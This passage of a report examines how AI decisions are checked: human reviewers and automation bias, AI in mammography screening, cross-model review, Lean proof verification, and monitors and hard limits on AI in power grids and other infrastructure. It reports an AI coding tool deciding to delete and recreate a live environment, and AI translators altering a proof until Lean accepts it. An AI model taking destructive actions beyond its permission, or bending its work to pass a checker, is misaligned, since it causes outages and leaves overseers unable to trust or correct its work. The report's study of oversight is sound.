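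People saw the right answer after each of 100 trials, so they could learn what the scores meant. Reviewers at work may not find out for months, if ever, whether a recommendation was right. The advantage also depends on the person having a useful answer to fall back on. Someone who knows almost nothing about the task does best by accepting whatever the AI recommends, so the result depends only on the AI's accuracy.

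These results are compatible with Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that showing people an AI system's confidence made no significant difference on average, because many of the confidence scores in those experiments may have carried little information.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) tested a warning from outside the AI, with a promising result. In the trial, 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9 points. Because they saw both the lights and the accuracy figure, the trial cannot separate the two effects.

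### Two thousand recommendations a shift

Even a skilled and sceptical reviewer needs time. Suppose an AI system makes 2,000 recommendations during an eight-hour shift and each takes 30 seconds to review. Reviewing them all would take 16.7 hours. One person working the whole shift without breaks would have about 14 seconds for each.

The reviewer must also follow up on the recommendations that look wrong. Suppose 20 of the 2,000 are wrong and the reviewer, like the checker in the earlier example, catches 60% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of right answers. The reviewer then flags 12 wrong recommendations and 99 right ones. Investigating all 111 at five minutes each takes another 9.25 hours. The whole job takes about 26 hours, or more than three full shifts, and the reviewer still misses 8 errors.

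One reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each recommendation can read 960 in eight hours, with no time left for follow-up. If they pick the 960 at random, they will see about 10 of the 20 errors and catch about 6.

A reviewer could catch many more errors in the same hours by reading the least confident recommendations first. If the confidence score were as informative as the 89% one in the dots experiment, and scores followed bell curves, the 960 lowest-scoring recommendations would include about 19 of the 20 errors, and the reviewer would catch about 11 of them. The system's most confident errors would still go unreviewed, so an organisation would need to read a random sample of high-scoring recommendations to find out how common those errors are.

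When reviewers have too much work, they are also tempted to have AI do the checking. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, cites a 404 Media report that several contractors who graded ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do it.

### The Amazon outages

A dispute over outages at Amazon shows how hard it can be to tell whether a human check failed. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that an AI coding tool called Kiro had caused a 13-hour interruption at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, in December 2025. Four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro make changes, and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The engineers did not get a second person's approval, which was normally required.

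Amazon replied that the cause was user error, not AI. It said an engineer's role had the wrong access settings, which could have caused the same problem with any tool. It also said that the interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their costs, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer asked about it. Amazon nevertheless added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

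The two accounts differ more on blame than on what happened. Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro normally asks for authorisation before acting, but that this engineer had broader permissions than expected. Even if Kiro had asked, the request might have gone only to the engineer who was already relying on it. A colleague asked to approve deleting a live system would have had good reason to object.

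The newspaper also reported an earlier disruption involving another Amazon AI tool. Amazon told the newspaper that user error caused both incidents and that the earlier one did not affect a service that AWS customers use. It later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

More outages hit Amazon's shopping site in March 2026. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but that someone deleted the reference before a meeting about them. Amazon said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

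By Amazon's account, an engineer followed wrong advice from a machine, which is an error of commission. A second engineer who checked the advice against the same wiki would have found that it matched. To find the problem, that engineer would have had to check the current state of the system or ask a colleague who knew that the wiki page was out of date.

Accounts of the new rules also conflict. The Financial Times article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools, and said the newspaper had corrected some of its initial claims.

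NDTV, citing documents obtained by Business Insider, reported a 90-day "code safety reset" covering about 335 critical systems at Amazon. Two people had to review each change, and engineers had to use a formal documentation and approval tool. These requirements could be consistent with Amazon's denial if they applied to all changes, whether or not AI had helped write them.

According to the same documents, 6.3 million orders were lost in an outage on 5 March, after someone made a change without going through the formal approval process. An AI tool had contributed to an outage three days earlier, in which 120,000 orders were lost. The larger outage therefore followed an ordinary skipped check, and a rule aimed only at AI-assisted changes might not have prevented it.

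Requiring two reviewers also adds to reviewers' workload. NDTV reports that AI tools had already strained the usual reviews by letting engineers produce more code. Doubling the number of reviews as the amount of code grows will take far more time, unless the company limits the requirement to its most important systems, as the reset did. None of these accounts gives error rates before and after the new rules, so they cannot show whether the extra reviews worked.

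### What a useful reviewer needs

Critics of human review have good evidence that adding a person can make decisions worse when the AI is more accurate than the person. Some also object to the position it puts the reviewer in. McClune argues that the EU's AI Act requires someone who can override the system, while the systems penalise that person. Her article is an opinion piece, but the capacity example shows how this could happen. A reviewer can approve ten recommendations in the five minutes it takes to investigate one, so a manager who counts completed reviews will reward approval.

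The case for human review is strongest where people know something the AI does not. In many of the older experiments, people working alone beat the AI, and in those experiments people and AI together usually did better than either alone. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians almost always resisted wrong advice when its sources did not support it. A person may also recognise when a recommendation falls outside what the system was built for, or refuse an action that would do serious harm. Average accuracy on written cases hardly measures these contributions.

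A reviewer therefore first needs evidence from outside the system, such as the patient's chart for a recommended drug dose or a test on the running system for a software change. Having the evidence is not enough, since Skitka's students followed wrong instructions with accurate gauges in front of them. Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's answer forces the reviewer to consult the evidence, but it takes longer, and people may still abandon a right answer after seeing the AI's, as they did with the dermatology questions.

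The reviewer also needs enough time for the reading and the follow-up. An organisation that cannot provide that time would do better to review fewer recommendations properly, choosing those where an error would do the most harm or the AI is least likely to be right.

A competent checker can tell when the AI is wrong, which is not quite the same as being good at the job. Very experienced radiologists still followed many of the wrong suggestions. In Skitka's experiment, training on the specific ways people over-rely on machines reduced errors of commission, but the physicians in Pakistan could still be misled by planted errors after 20 hours of AI training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommends giving people accurate expectations of how a system performs, and notes that automation bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

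A reviewer must be able to refuse an action without the agreement of the person who wants it. Managers can check whether reviewers really have this authority by looking at what happens after refusals. If managers routinely overturn justified refusals, or if reviewers who object fall behind on their targets, reviewers will learn to approve.

An organisation can measure reviewers' attention by planting known errors among the real recommendations and counting how many each reviewer catches. If a reviewer catches 24 of 40 in a week, the estimated catch rate is 60%, plus or minus roughly 15 percentage points, which may be too imprecise to show a small change. The planted errors also need to resemble the system's real ones, because obvious ones will make reviewers look better than they are. Someone must remove any that reviewers miss before they cause harm.

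Planting errors also lets an organisation give each reviewer feedback, and expecting such feedback restored people's effort in Cymek's experiments. If reviewers keep missing planted errors even with enough time, the organisation knows that their approval adds little protection and can change the review before a real error gets through.

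## When an AI system is the second checker

An AI system can also check people's work. It does not get tired or bored after hundreds of normal cases, which should suit it to work where errors are rare, such as breast screening. Fewer than one in 100 women screened has cancer, and European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray) so that the second can catch what the first missed.

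A second radiologist adds less than they would if the two readers' misses were independent. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* describes a Danish cohort of 257,671 mammograms in which the first reader caught 63.7% of cancers and double reading caught 73.9%. Two equally good readers with independent misses would have caught 86.8%. Some cancers are very hard to see. The researchers counted every cancer diagnosed within two years of the mammogram, and some of those may have left no visible sign at the time.

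### The Swedish mammography trial

The largest test of AI as a checker in breast screening is a randomised trial in southwest Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers assigned 105,934 women to either the usual reading by two radiologists or AI-supported reading.

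In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that the radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists first read the image without the marks. Radiologists always made the final decision on whether to call a woman back for more tests.

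An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women shows how well the scores sorted the cases. These are the figures for the AI group:

| Risk score | Women | Radiologists per image | Cancers found | Women per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | About 5,100 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | 14 |

The second radiologist therefore read only about 7% of the images, but these contained 85% of the cancers found. The table cannot show the cancers that both the program and the single radiologist missed. Those would appear later as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. The trial's main purpose was to find out whether AI-supported reading led to more interval cancers.

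The table below combines the final results with the counts in Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. The interval cancer numbers are calculated from the published rates.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | About 82 | About 93 |
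| Catch rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False-alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

AI-supported reading caught a larger share of cancers with 44% fewer readings and the same false-alarm rate. This means the radiologists had become better at telling cancers from healthy tissue, with d′ rising from about 2.8 to 3.0, rather than just more willing to call women back.

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower in the AI group, but the margin of error ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept up to 20% more interval cancers in return for less work, so the result met their standard, but it does not establish that AI reduced interval cancers.

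The catch rate is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so it can rise without a matching fall in interval cancers. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Radiologists may have found dangerous cancers unusually early, which would be a benefit, or found some that would never have harmed anyone (overdiagnosis). The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. If the extra cancers were mostly early finds, later screening rounds should find fewer cancers.

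### Showing or hiding the AI's opinion

The radiologists in the AI group made a primed check, because they knew the program's score. Lång and colleagues intended this, expecting the score to make radiologists more ready to flag high-risk images and less ready to flag low-risk ones. This helps when the scores are accurate, but it could lead a radiologist to pass a cancer that the program had scored as low-risk. The researchers warn that such over-reliance could grow as people come to trust the system.

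In another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, the radiologists did not see the AI's result, and a high AI score sent the image to a group discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Two radiologists plus AI did better than two radiologists alone. The meta-analysis *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with a margin of error from no difference to 9% more.

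Both ways of using AI therefore seem to work, at least with experienced radiologists. None of these trials compared them directly, so it is unclear whether showing or hiding the AI's opinion is better. The trial with 105,934 women also cannot separate the effect of the scores from that of the marks. It used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and the same 16 radiologists at one centre read all the images in the interim analysis.

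### Errors that AI exposed in expert work

In breast screening, a biopsy or a later diagnosis can show whether the radiologist or the program was right. Tests of AI in research usually treat an expert's answer as correct, so a right answer from the AI can count as an error when the expert is wrong.

The question can also be flawed. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from experts. Most of the calculations would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached the right final answer on 49 of them without human hints. An automated analysis of the answers then found two questions that did not fully specify their conventions, so more than one answer was defensible. The answer key accepts the conventions that the AI agents chose.

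Other physics tests have worse faults. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts audited model answers that had been marked wrong on six sets of physics questions. In 63% of these cases, the test itself was at fault, for example because the reference solution was wrong or the question left out an assumption. Disagreement with a good model is therefore a useful sign that an expert's answer needs rechecking. But auditing only the disagreements misses questions where the model and the expert made the same error.

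Mathematicians can check a proof more strictly by rewriting it in Lean, a programming language precise enough for a computer to verify every step. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents to rewrite the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which runs to about 15,000 pages. The agents and staff finished the Lean version in 24 days.

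The work exposed many problems in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as typos, wrong table entries and missing conditions, but 34 were more serious. The largest concerned a step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that they completed the proof by another route. Generations of mathematicians had relied on the classification, which was correct despite the flaws in its published proof.

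Some flaws that such a check reveals may not surprise experts. Axiom's system also flagged an assumption that the economist Robert Aumann had stated but not proved in a 1976 theorem. QOSHE's *Economists have been teaching a broken proof for 50 years* (2026), a copy of a Fortune article, reports that when the economist Scott Kominers asked colleagues about it, they replied that Aumann knew this. Someone who understands the subject still has to judge whether a gap is an error, an omission or something that every expert knows how to fill.

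These examples show that AI can help find errors that experts have overlooked for decades. Unlike the mammography trial, they do not give a catch rate. Nobody knows whether any of the experts' physics answers that the AI agreed with are wrong.

### One AI model checking another

In cross-model review, a second AI model, rather than a person, checks the work of the first. This is appealing because a model tends to accept its own errors more readily than other models accept them, but a different model may not find more errors in practice.

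Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this on 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, all in Korean: ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors, such as a wrong fact, a contradiction or a missing function. Song ran 900 reviews under ten conditions, with Claude itself and three models from other companies as reviewers.

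The table compares reviews in which the reviewer received the work but not the original request. Claude reviewed the work in a new conversation, without the exchange that had produced it.

| Reviewer | Planted errors caught | Flags that matched a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 27.1% | 31.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8% | 27.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.3% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.9% | 34.2% |

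Every reviewer missed most of the planted errors. Most flags did not match a planted error, although some may have marked real faults that Song had not planted. GPT-5.4 did not score significantly better than Claude on a combined measure of catching errors and avoiding false alarms.

The difference was clearer with pairs of reviews. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two reviews by Claude found 64 (42.7%). Allowing for the margin of error, this 14-point difference could be as small as 6.7 points or as large as 22.

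Claude's first review found 56 errors, and GPT-5.4's found 64. Both reviews caught 35 of the same errors, so GPT-5.4 added 29 that Claude had missed, whereas a second Claude review added only 8. But the two models tended to miss the same errors. If their misses had been independent, they would have found about 96 errors between them instead of 85.

Adding a review by a third model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, raised the share of errors found only from 56.7% to 58.0%. The errors left after two reviews may have been hard for all three models, just as independently written programs tend to fail on the same difficult cases.

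### A different model or a better one

In Song's main comparison, GPT-5.4 was both a different model from Claude and, on this task, apparently a better reviewer, so either difference could explain the result. Similarly, if a hospital replaced one of two junior nurses with a senior nurse from another ward and the pair then caught more errors, the improvement could have come from the senior nurse's experience or from having someone with different habits.

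On the 29 pieces of work for which Song had complete results, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors, and the mixed pair found 82. This difference of about 4 percentage points could easily be due to chance, because the margin of error runs from 2 points worse to 10 points better for the mixed pair. Using a different model may help somewhat, but most of the gain might have come from using a better reviewer.

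The weaker models' results are consistent with this explanation. Gemini 2.5 Flash also differed from Claude, but it caught fewer errors. A clearer experiment would use two models that catch the same number of errors on their own, and have each write half of the work. If a mixed pair still did better than two reviews by either model, the difference between the models would be the likely reason.

The type of work may also matter. On the combined score, Claude did better than GPT-5.4 on its own code (40.7% against 37.2%) but much worse on its own tutorials (24.5% against 42.1%). Song did not test these differences for statistical significance, and each type had only ten pieces.

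A different model also makes its own errors. Song attributed 9.4% of the other models' unmatched flags to those models' own training. In most of these, the reviewing model flagged a feature or tool as nonexistent when it probably existed. An older model may lack information about software released after its training, so it can reject correct work that uses that software.

Asking Claude to look again in the same conversation worked poorly. Its second pass caught 22.7% of the errors, and only 21.0% of its flags matched an error. The prompt may partly explain this result, because it told Claude to concentrate on parts it had not mentioned the first time.

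### Problems with Song's data

The 14-point gain is uncertain because Song has no raw output from Claude's reviews, only files into which another program had copied the findings. In one set of 30 reviews, 92% of the descriptions also appeared word for word in the script that created the files. Song excluded that set because Claude might not have written the descriptions, and treats the remaining Claude records as unverified.

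A program decided whether each flag matched a planted error. It could count a flag as a match for naming the right line, even if the reviewer had misunderstood the error. It also looked for Korean keywords, but 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the first run were in English. This could have lowered Claude's score and exaggerated the benefit of adding GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 could also read files in its working folder. Song has no record of which folder that was, so GPT-5.4 might have had access to the answer files, though none of its findings mentioned them.

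The result also depends on which reviews are combined. Claude found 56, 37 and 29 errors in its three sets of reviews, a wide range for the same model doing the same task. Depending on which sets Song combined, mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found 30.0% to 42.7%. It is somewhat reassuring that mixed pairs did better in every combination, but the combinations reuse the same reviews, so they are not separate experiments.

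Song also reanalysed public data on 900 answers by older models, of which 649 were wrong. In these data, replacing one of two same-model reviews with one by Claude 3 Opus raised the catch rate by only 0.5 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The task and the models were different, so this does not refute the main result, but it makes it unwise to assume that any second model will bring a gain of 14 points.

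### When two models choose the same wrong answer

By Song's account, an earlier and much broader study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025), analysed more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing at random among the three wrong ones would agree a third of the time.

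People often compare two models' answers and investigate only when they differ. Suppose each model gets 10% of questions wrong, both are wrong on 5%, and they give the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases. The comparison would miss errors on 3% of questions. If the models erred independently and chose at random among three wrong options, it would miss errors on only about 0.3%.

Kim and colleagues also found that the errors of larger and more accurate models were more strongly correlated. One likely reason is that better models no longer make the easy errors, so their remaining errors are on questions that mislead almost every model. Two models may also have learned from much the same text, including the same false statements.

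Faulty tests may explain part of the pattern. If the answer key is wrong, two good models can both give the right answer and appear to share an error. The physics audit shows that such faults can account for a large share of strong models' apparent errors. The audit covered different tests from those Kim and colleagues used, so the size of the effect on their results is unknown.

The two studies are compatible, because two models can share many errors and still find more together than either does alone, as Claude and GPT-5.4 did. But agreement between two leading models is weaker evidence that an answer is right than one would expect from their separate accuracy rates, and this problem may grow as models improve.

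### Tests and other automatic checks

Another option is a check that does not depend on a model's judgement. A software test, for example, runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. Whether the code passes does not depend on how convincing it looks or how confident its author was.

Tests catch only errors that affect the cases someone chose to test. Most of the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment passed every initial test but failed later. Tests can also contain the same misunderstanding as the program. If a model misreads a request to count working days and includes Saturdays in both the program and its test, the program will pass. A person or another model working only from the original request might write a test that exposes the error.

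Elimelech and colleagues' program for checking mathematical working has similar strengths and limits. It can help a model correct a faulty calculation, but it cannot supply a method the model does not know. For the largest of the three models tested, most of the improvement came on problems it had sometimes solved without help. Checking one equation takes about 25 milliseconds, and models used only 6% to 7% more tokens when the program checked their work, so it takes much less computation than having another model read every line.

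### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Lean's check is much stricter than a set of tests, which can sample only some cases. A proof covers every case to which its statement applies, and Lean accepts it only if each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the basic assumptions of the system. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that its proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms and contained no placeholders for steps to be proved later.

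Lean can still confirm a correct proof of the wrong statement. The mathematician John Baez described a case in which an AI system called Aristotle was working on a problem posed by Paul Erdős. The Lean version contained an error that made the problem easy, and Aristotle found a trivial proof. Every step was valid, but the proof didn't solve the original problem.

A Lean proof can also establish the right theorem without confirming the written argument it accompanies. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, examined OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can become infinite. They found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written one. An AI model translating an argument into Lean can change it until Lean accepts it, and may repair or replace a faulty step in the process. The theorem is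 then proved, but a reader who wants to learn from the paper or reuse its method cannot rely on the Lean check.

The three researchers also prove that resolving the ambiguities in ordinary mathematical writing is harder than any problem a computer can solve in general, so no automatic translator can be perfect for every text. A mathematician can still read a particular statement in Lean and decide whether it has the intended meaning.

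The checker may contain an error. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a fault in the proof checker Lean that allowed a bogus proof of the theorem to pass. Lean's developers have since fixed it. Trail of Bits exploited the fault on purpose, so its bogus proof is not evidence against Anthropic's proof. People can guard against such faults by rechecking a proof on a corrected version of the checker.

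The mathematics blog Xena, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), recommends testing AI-written Lean code before relying on it, and says that nobody has yet done this systematically for many recent results. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Three papers have since been retracted because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code. This is only weak evidence that Lean prevents such errors, because even if Lean made no difference, there would be about a one in six chance that all three papers lacked it.

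The proof of the classification of finite simple groups has 43.1 million lines, far more than any person could check, but someone who trusts Lean to check the steps can concentrate on the final statement, the definitions it uses and any added axioms. Much high-stakes work can't be checked this way. Nobody can write down the conditions for a good medical decision precisely enough for Lean to confirm that a patient should have an operation, so the second check of that decision still depends on someone's judgement or on what happens to the patient.

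## Who verifies AI decisions in critical infrastructure

No proof checker can confirm that a power grid will work properly tomorrow, because weather, demand and equipment keep changing. Yet grids, water systems and transport networks increasingly rely on AI. According to HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure*, utilities use it to balance electricity supply and spot odd behaviour on the grid, and transport operators use it to coordinate traffic. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) point out in *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, that people may lose power or water when a utility's AI control system fails, whereas a bank customer may get a needless fraud alert when the bank's AI model fails.

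No single body verifies all AI decisions in critical infrastructure. Engineers can examine a system before it goes into use, an operator can review a decision before it takes effect, and investigators can go through the records afterwards. Each relies on different evidence and has different power to stop the system.

| Object of the check | Who usually checks | Evidence | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
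| The system before use | Developer, supplier and operator; in some sectors a regulator or outside assessor | Tests, simulations, design documents | The operator can refuse to install it; some regulators can withhold approval |
| Each decision | Control-room staff or automatic protection | Instruments, other sensors, the AI's recommendation | Can reject, override or disconnect |
| The record afterwards | Operator, regulator, accident investigator or auditor | Logs, sensor data, incident reports | Some can order changes or withdraw permission, but the decision has already taken effect |

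In the United States, 80% of the owners and operators of critical infrastructure are private companies, according to OpenMined's *Moving Fast Doesn't Have to Break Things*. Much of the checking therefore falls to the companies that buy and run the AI systems.

### Before a system goes into use

The most detailed official advice on these checks is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote it with eight other agencies, and the nine agencies represent seven countries. Operational technology means computers that monitor or control physical equipment, such as pumps, valves and circuit breakers.

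In voluntary guidance, CISA advises operators to test an AI system on separate test equipment, then in a more realistic setting with real hardware, and only then in production. It also advises them to ask suppliers which software components a product contains, where its AI model runs and how to switch off the AI features. CISA advises suppliers to tell their customers if they discover that their AI can give bad advice.

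Testing is weak evidence about rare failures. An operator needs about 30 years of operation without a dangerous failure to be 95% confident that a controller fails dangerously less than once in ten years on average, because a controller that failed at that rate would still have a 5% chance (e^(−30/10)) of running that long without one.

Ten identical controllers could build up 30 years of operating experience in three years, but only if they operated under the full range of conditions. A new version of the model would weaken the evidence because it might fail in different ways. A change in the plant would also weaken the evidence, since it can make an unchanged model less accurate.

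Commercial pressure can shorten the tests further. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Lee (2026) argues that boards and investors are pushing AI into industrial control faster than engineers can validate it. Lee runs Dragos, a company that sells security monitoring for industrial control systems, and gives no figures for how much testing time has fallen.

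### Reviewing a decision as it is made

How much a person can check depends mainly on how long the decision can wait. If an AI predicts that a generator will fail within 30 days, engineers can put its recommendation through their normal change procedure. CISA suggests that staff check AI outputs against other evidence, such as a vibration sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses. This is closer to an independent check than rereading the AI's explanation, and it offers some protection against automation bias.

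An AI that adjusts equipment directly leaves operators less time to catch errors. CISA warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them, and advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment when no person is involved. It also says language models "almost certainly should not be used" to make safety decisions in these settings.

Language models have become much more capable since CISA published that advice in December 2025, so its main reason, that models can invent plausible but false information, is now somewhat weaker. But CISA also worried about automated decisions that change over time and about actions so closely linked that one failure triggers others, and greater accuracy does not remove either problem.

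According to CISA, simpler predictive models were typically used close to the equipment, while language models were mostly used in office systems. By September 2026, Lee was describing early adopters who were using AI in the control of physical processes, and others exploring AI agents for battery, solar and wind farms.

### Limits that act faster than a person

Nobody can approve hundreds of adjustments a second. Engineers can instead let a complex controller act freely within limits and have a much simpler system take over when the controller approaches those limits.

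The computer scientist Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes a design in which a sophisticated controller normally runs the equipment, a simple, well-tested controller stands by, and a monitor selects which one has control. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, whose new flight controller was backed up by one based on the control laws of the older Boeing 747.

The monitor has to act before the equipment reaches a dangerous state, while the simple controller can still recover. Its rule is roughly:

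switch if the present state + the worst change possible before the next check could be unrecoverable

Engineers then have to verify the monitor, the simple controller and the range of conditions from which it can recover, but they do not have to predict everything the complex controller might do. This makes the design attractive for AI, whose behaviour is hard to predict in every situation.

A power grid has protection of a similar kind. North American grids run at close to 60 hertz (cycles per second). When demand exceeds supply, the spinning generators slow down and the frequency falls. At first it falls at this rate:

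rate of fall = shortfall in power × 60 ÷ (2 × energy stored in the spinning machines)

Suppose an AI system that manages battery farms wrongly orders them all to charge at once, creating a shortfall of 3 gigawatts. If the grid's spinning machines hold 150 gigawatt-seconds of energy, the grid's frequency falls by 0.6 hertz per second. It reaches 59.3 hertz in about 1.2 seconds, too soon for an operator to understand the problem and respond.

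Relays measure the grid's frequency and, when it falls to 59.3 hertz, automatically open circuit breakers to disconnect some customers. If total demand is 50 gigawatts and the relays cut 5% of it, a 3-gigawatt shortfall shrinks to 0.5 gigawatts. The frequency then falls by only 0.1 hertz per second, which gives other power stations time to make up the difference. This calculation somewhat overstates the speed of the fall, because real generators would already have started to respond.

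The relays would act the same way whether an AI system or a power station breakdown caused the shortfall, but they protect the grid by cutting off customers. A limit closer to the AI could prevent the emergency. If the batteries' own controllers limited changes in total charging to 0.1 gigawatts per second, the same wrong order would take 30 seconds to create the full shortfall.

These limits need to be independent of the system they restrain. Suppose the AI pushes the grid past a safe limit once a year, and the protection fails one time in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail together about once in 1,000 years. But suppose both rely on the same sensor, and a fault in it makes both fail once every 50 years. They then fail together about once every 48 years, and a better relay would hardly help.

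Engineers can reduce this dependence by giving the protection system its own sensors, power supply and wiring, and by preventing the AI from changing the protection system's settings. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long required reactor designers to separate protection systems from control systems, so that a failure in the controls leaves adequate protection in place.

### What fixed limits cannot judge

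A power grid can stay within its frequency limits even when the plan for running it is bad. An AI system might schedule too few power stations for the evening, and every measurement would look normal until demand rose. A water company's AI could slowly drain a reservoir without breaking any limit on pressure or flow. Someone has to check the plan against a forecast or add a limit on reserves.

A simple relay also cannot account for who will be harmed. When it disconnects a district at 59.3 hertz, a hospital there loses power too, unless planners have put the hospital on a different circuit or given it backup power.

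Limits can also trigger when the fault they guard against has not occurred. On 14 August 2003, a relay disconnected an important transmission line in Ohio because it registered high current and low voltage as a short circuit. The line was actually overloaded because others had already failed, and its loss set off a cascade that left about 50 million people without power. The *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout in the United States and Canada* (U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, 2004) also found that the local utility's alarm software had stopped working almost two hours earlier. The operators did not know, so the lack of alarms looked like normal operation.

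Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that AI systems can handle uncertainty that resembles their training data but struggle with cascading failures that go beyond it. They recommend "bounded autonomy", which sets limits on what the AI may do on its own. The 2003 blackout suggests that designers should test those limits in cascading failures unlike the training data, because many devices, each following its own rule, can together make a failure worse.

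CISA advises operators to set thresholds at which they return to non-AI systems, for example when the AI's performance drops too far. This works only if the older system still runs and staff know how to use it.

### Checking the record afterwards

Investigators need to know what inputs the AI received, what commands it gave, and when. CISA recommends logging all of this under an identity used only by the AI, so that nobody confuses its actions with those of an employee or another machine. Even a complete log may not show why a model made a decision, and CISA says it is still unclear whether tools for explaining models are good enough for industrial control.

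Lee reports that too many operators cannot establish what happened after an incident, because they monitor their office computers but not their industrial equipment. In Dragos's data, industrial companies with comprehensive monitoring took an average of 5 days to detect and contain ransomware (software that locks computers until the victim pays), compared with an industry average of 42 days. Companies that monitor well may also be better at security in general, so monitoring may explain only part of the difference.

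Regulators can act on how an AI system behaves in use, as California did with Waymo's driverless taxis. Several of the taxis entered a freeway construction closure, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November 2026 the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, November 2026). Waymo said that nobody was hurt and there were no collisions. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but continued to serve city streets.

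In Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. That record is compatible with the freeway order, because closed freeway lanes account for a tiny share of those miles and the average may reveal very little about them. Several cars made the same error, probably because they run the same software, so adding more cars did not add independent judgement.

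The order could work because the early failures were visible and harmless, and because the state could ban one kind of driving without ending the service. A grid operator may not get such a warning, since the first visible failure could be a blackout. Switching off the AI may also be dangerous if nothing else is ready to take over.

### The EU's rules

The EU's AI Act is the broadest law on human oversight of AI. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*). Overseers must be able to disregard or reverse a system's output and stop the system safely with a stop button or similar control (European Commission, *Article 14*, official text).

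The high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act include AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, according to a summary by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

These duties do not apply until 2 December 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

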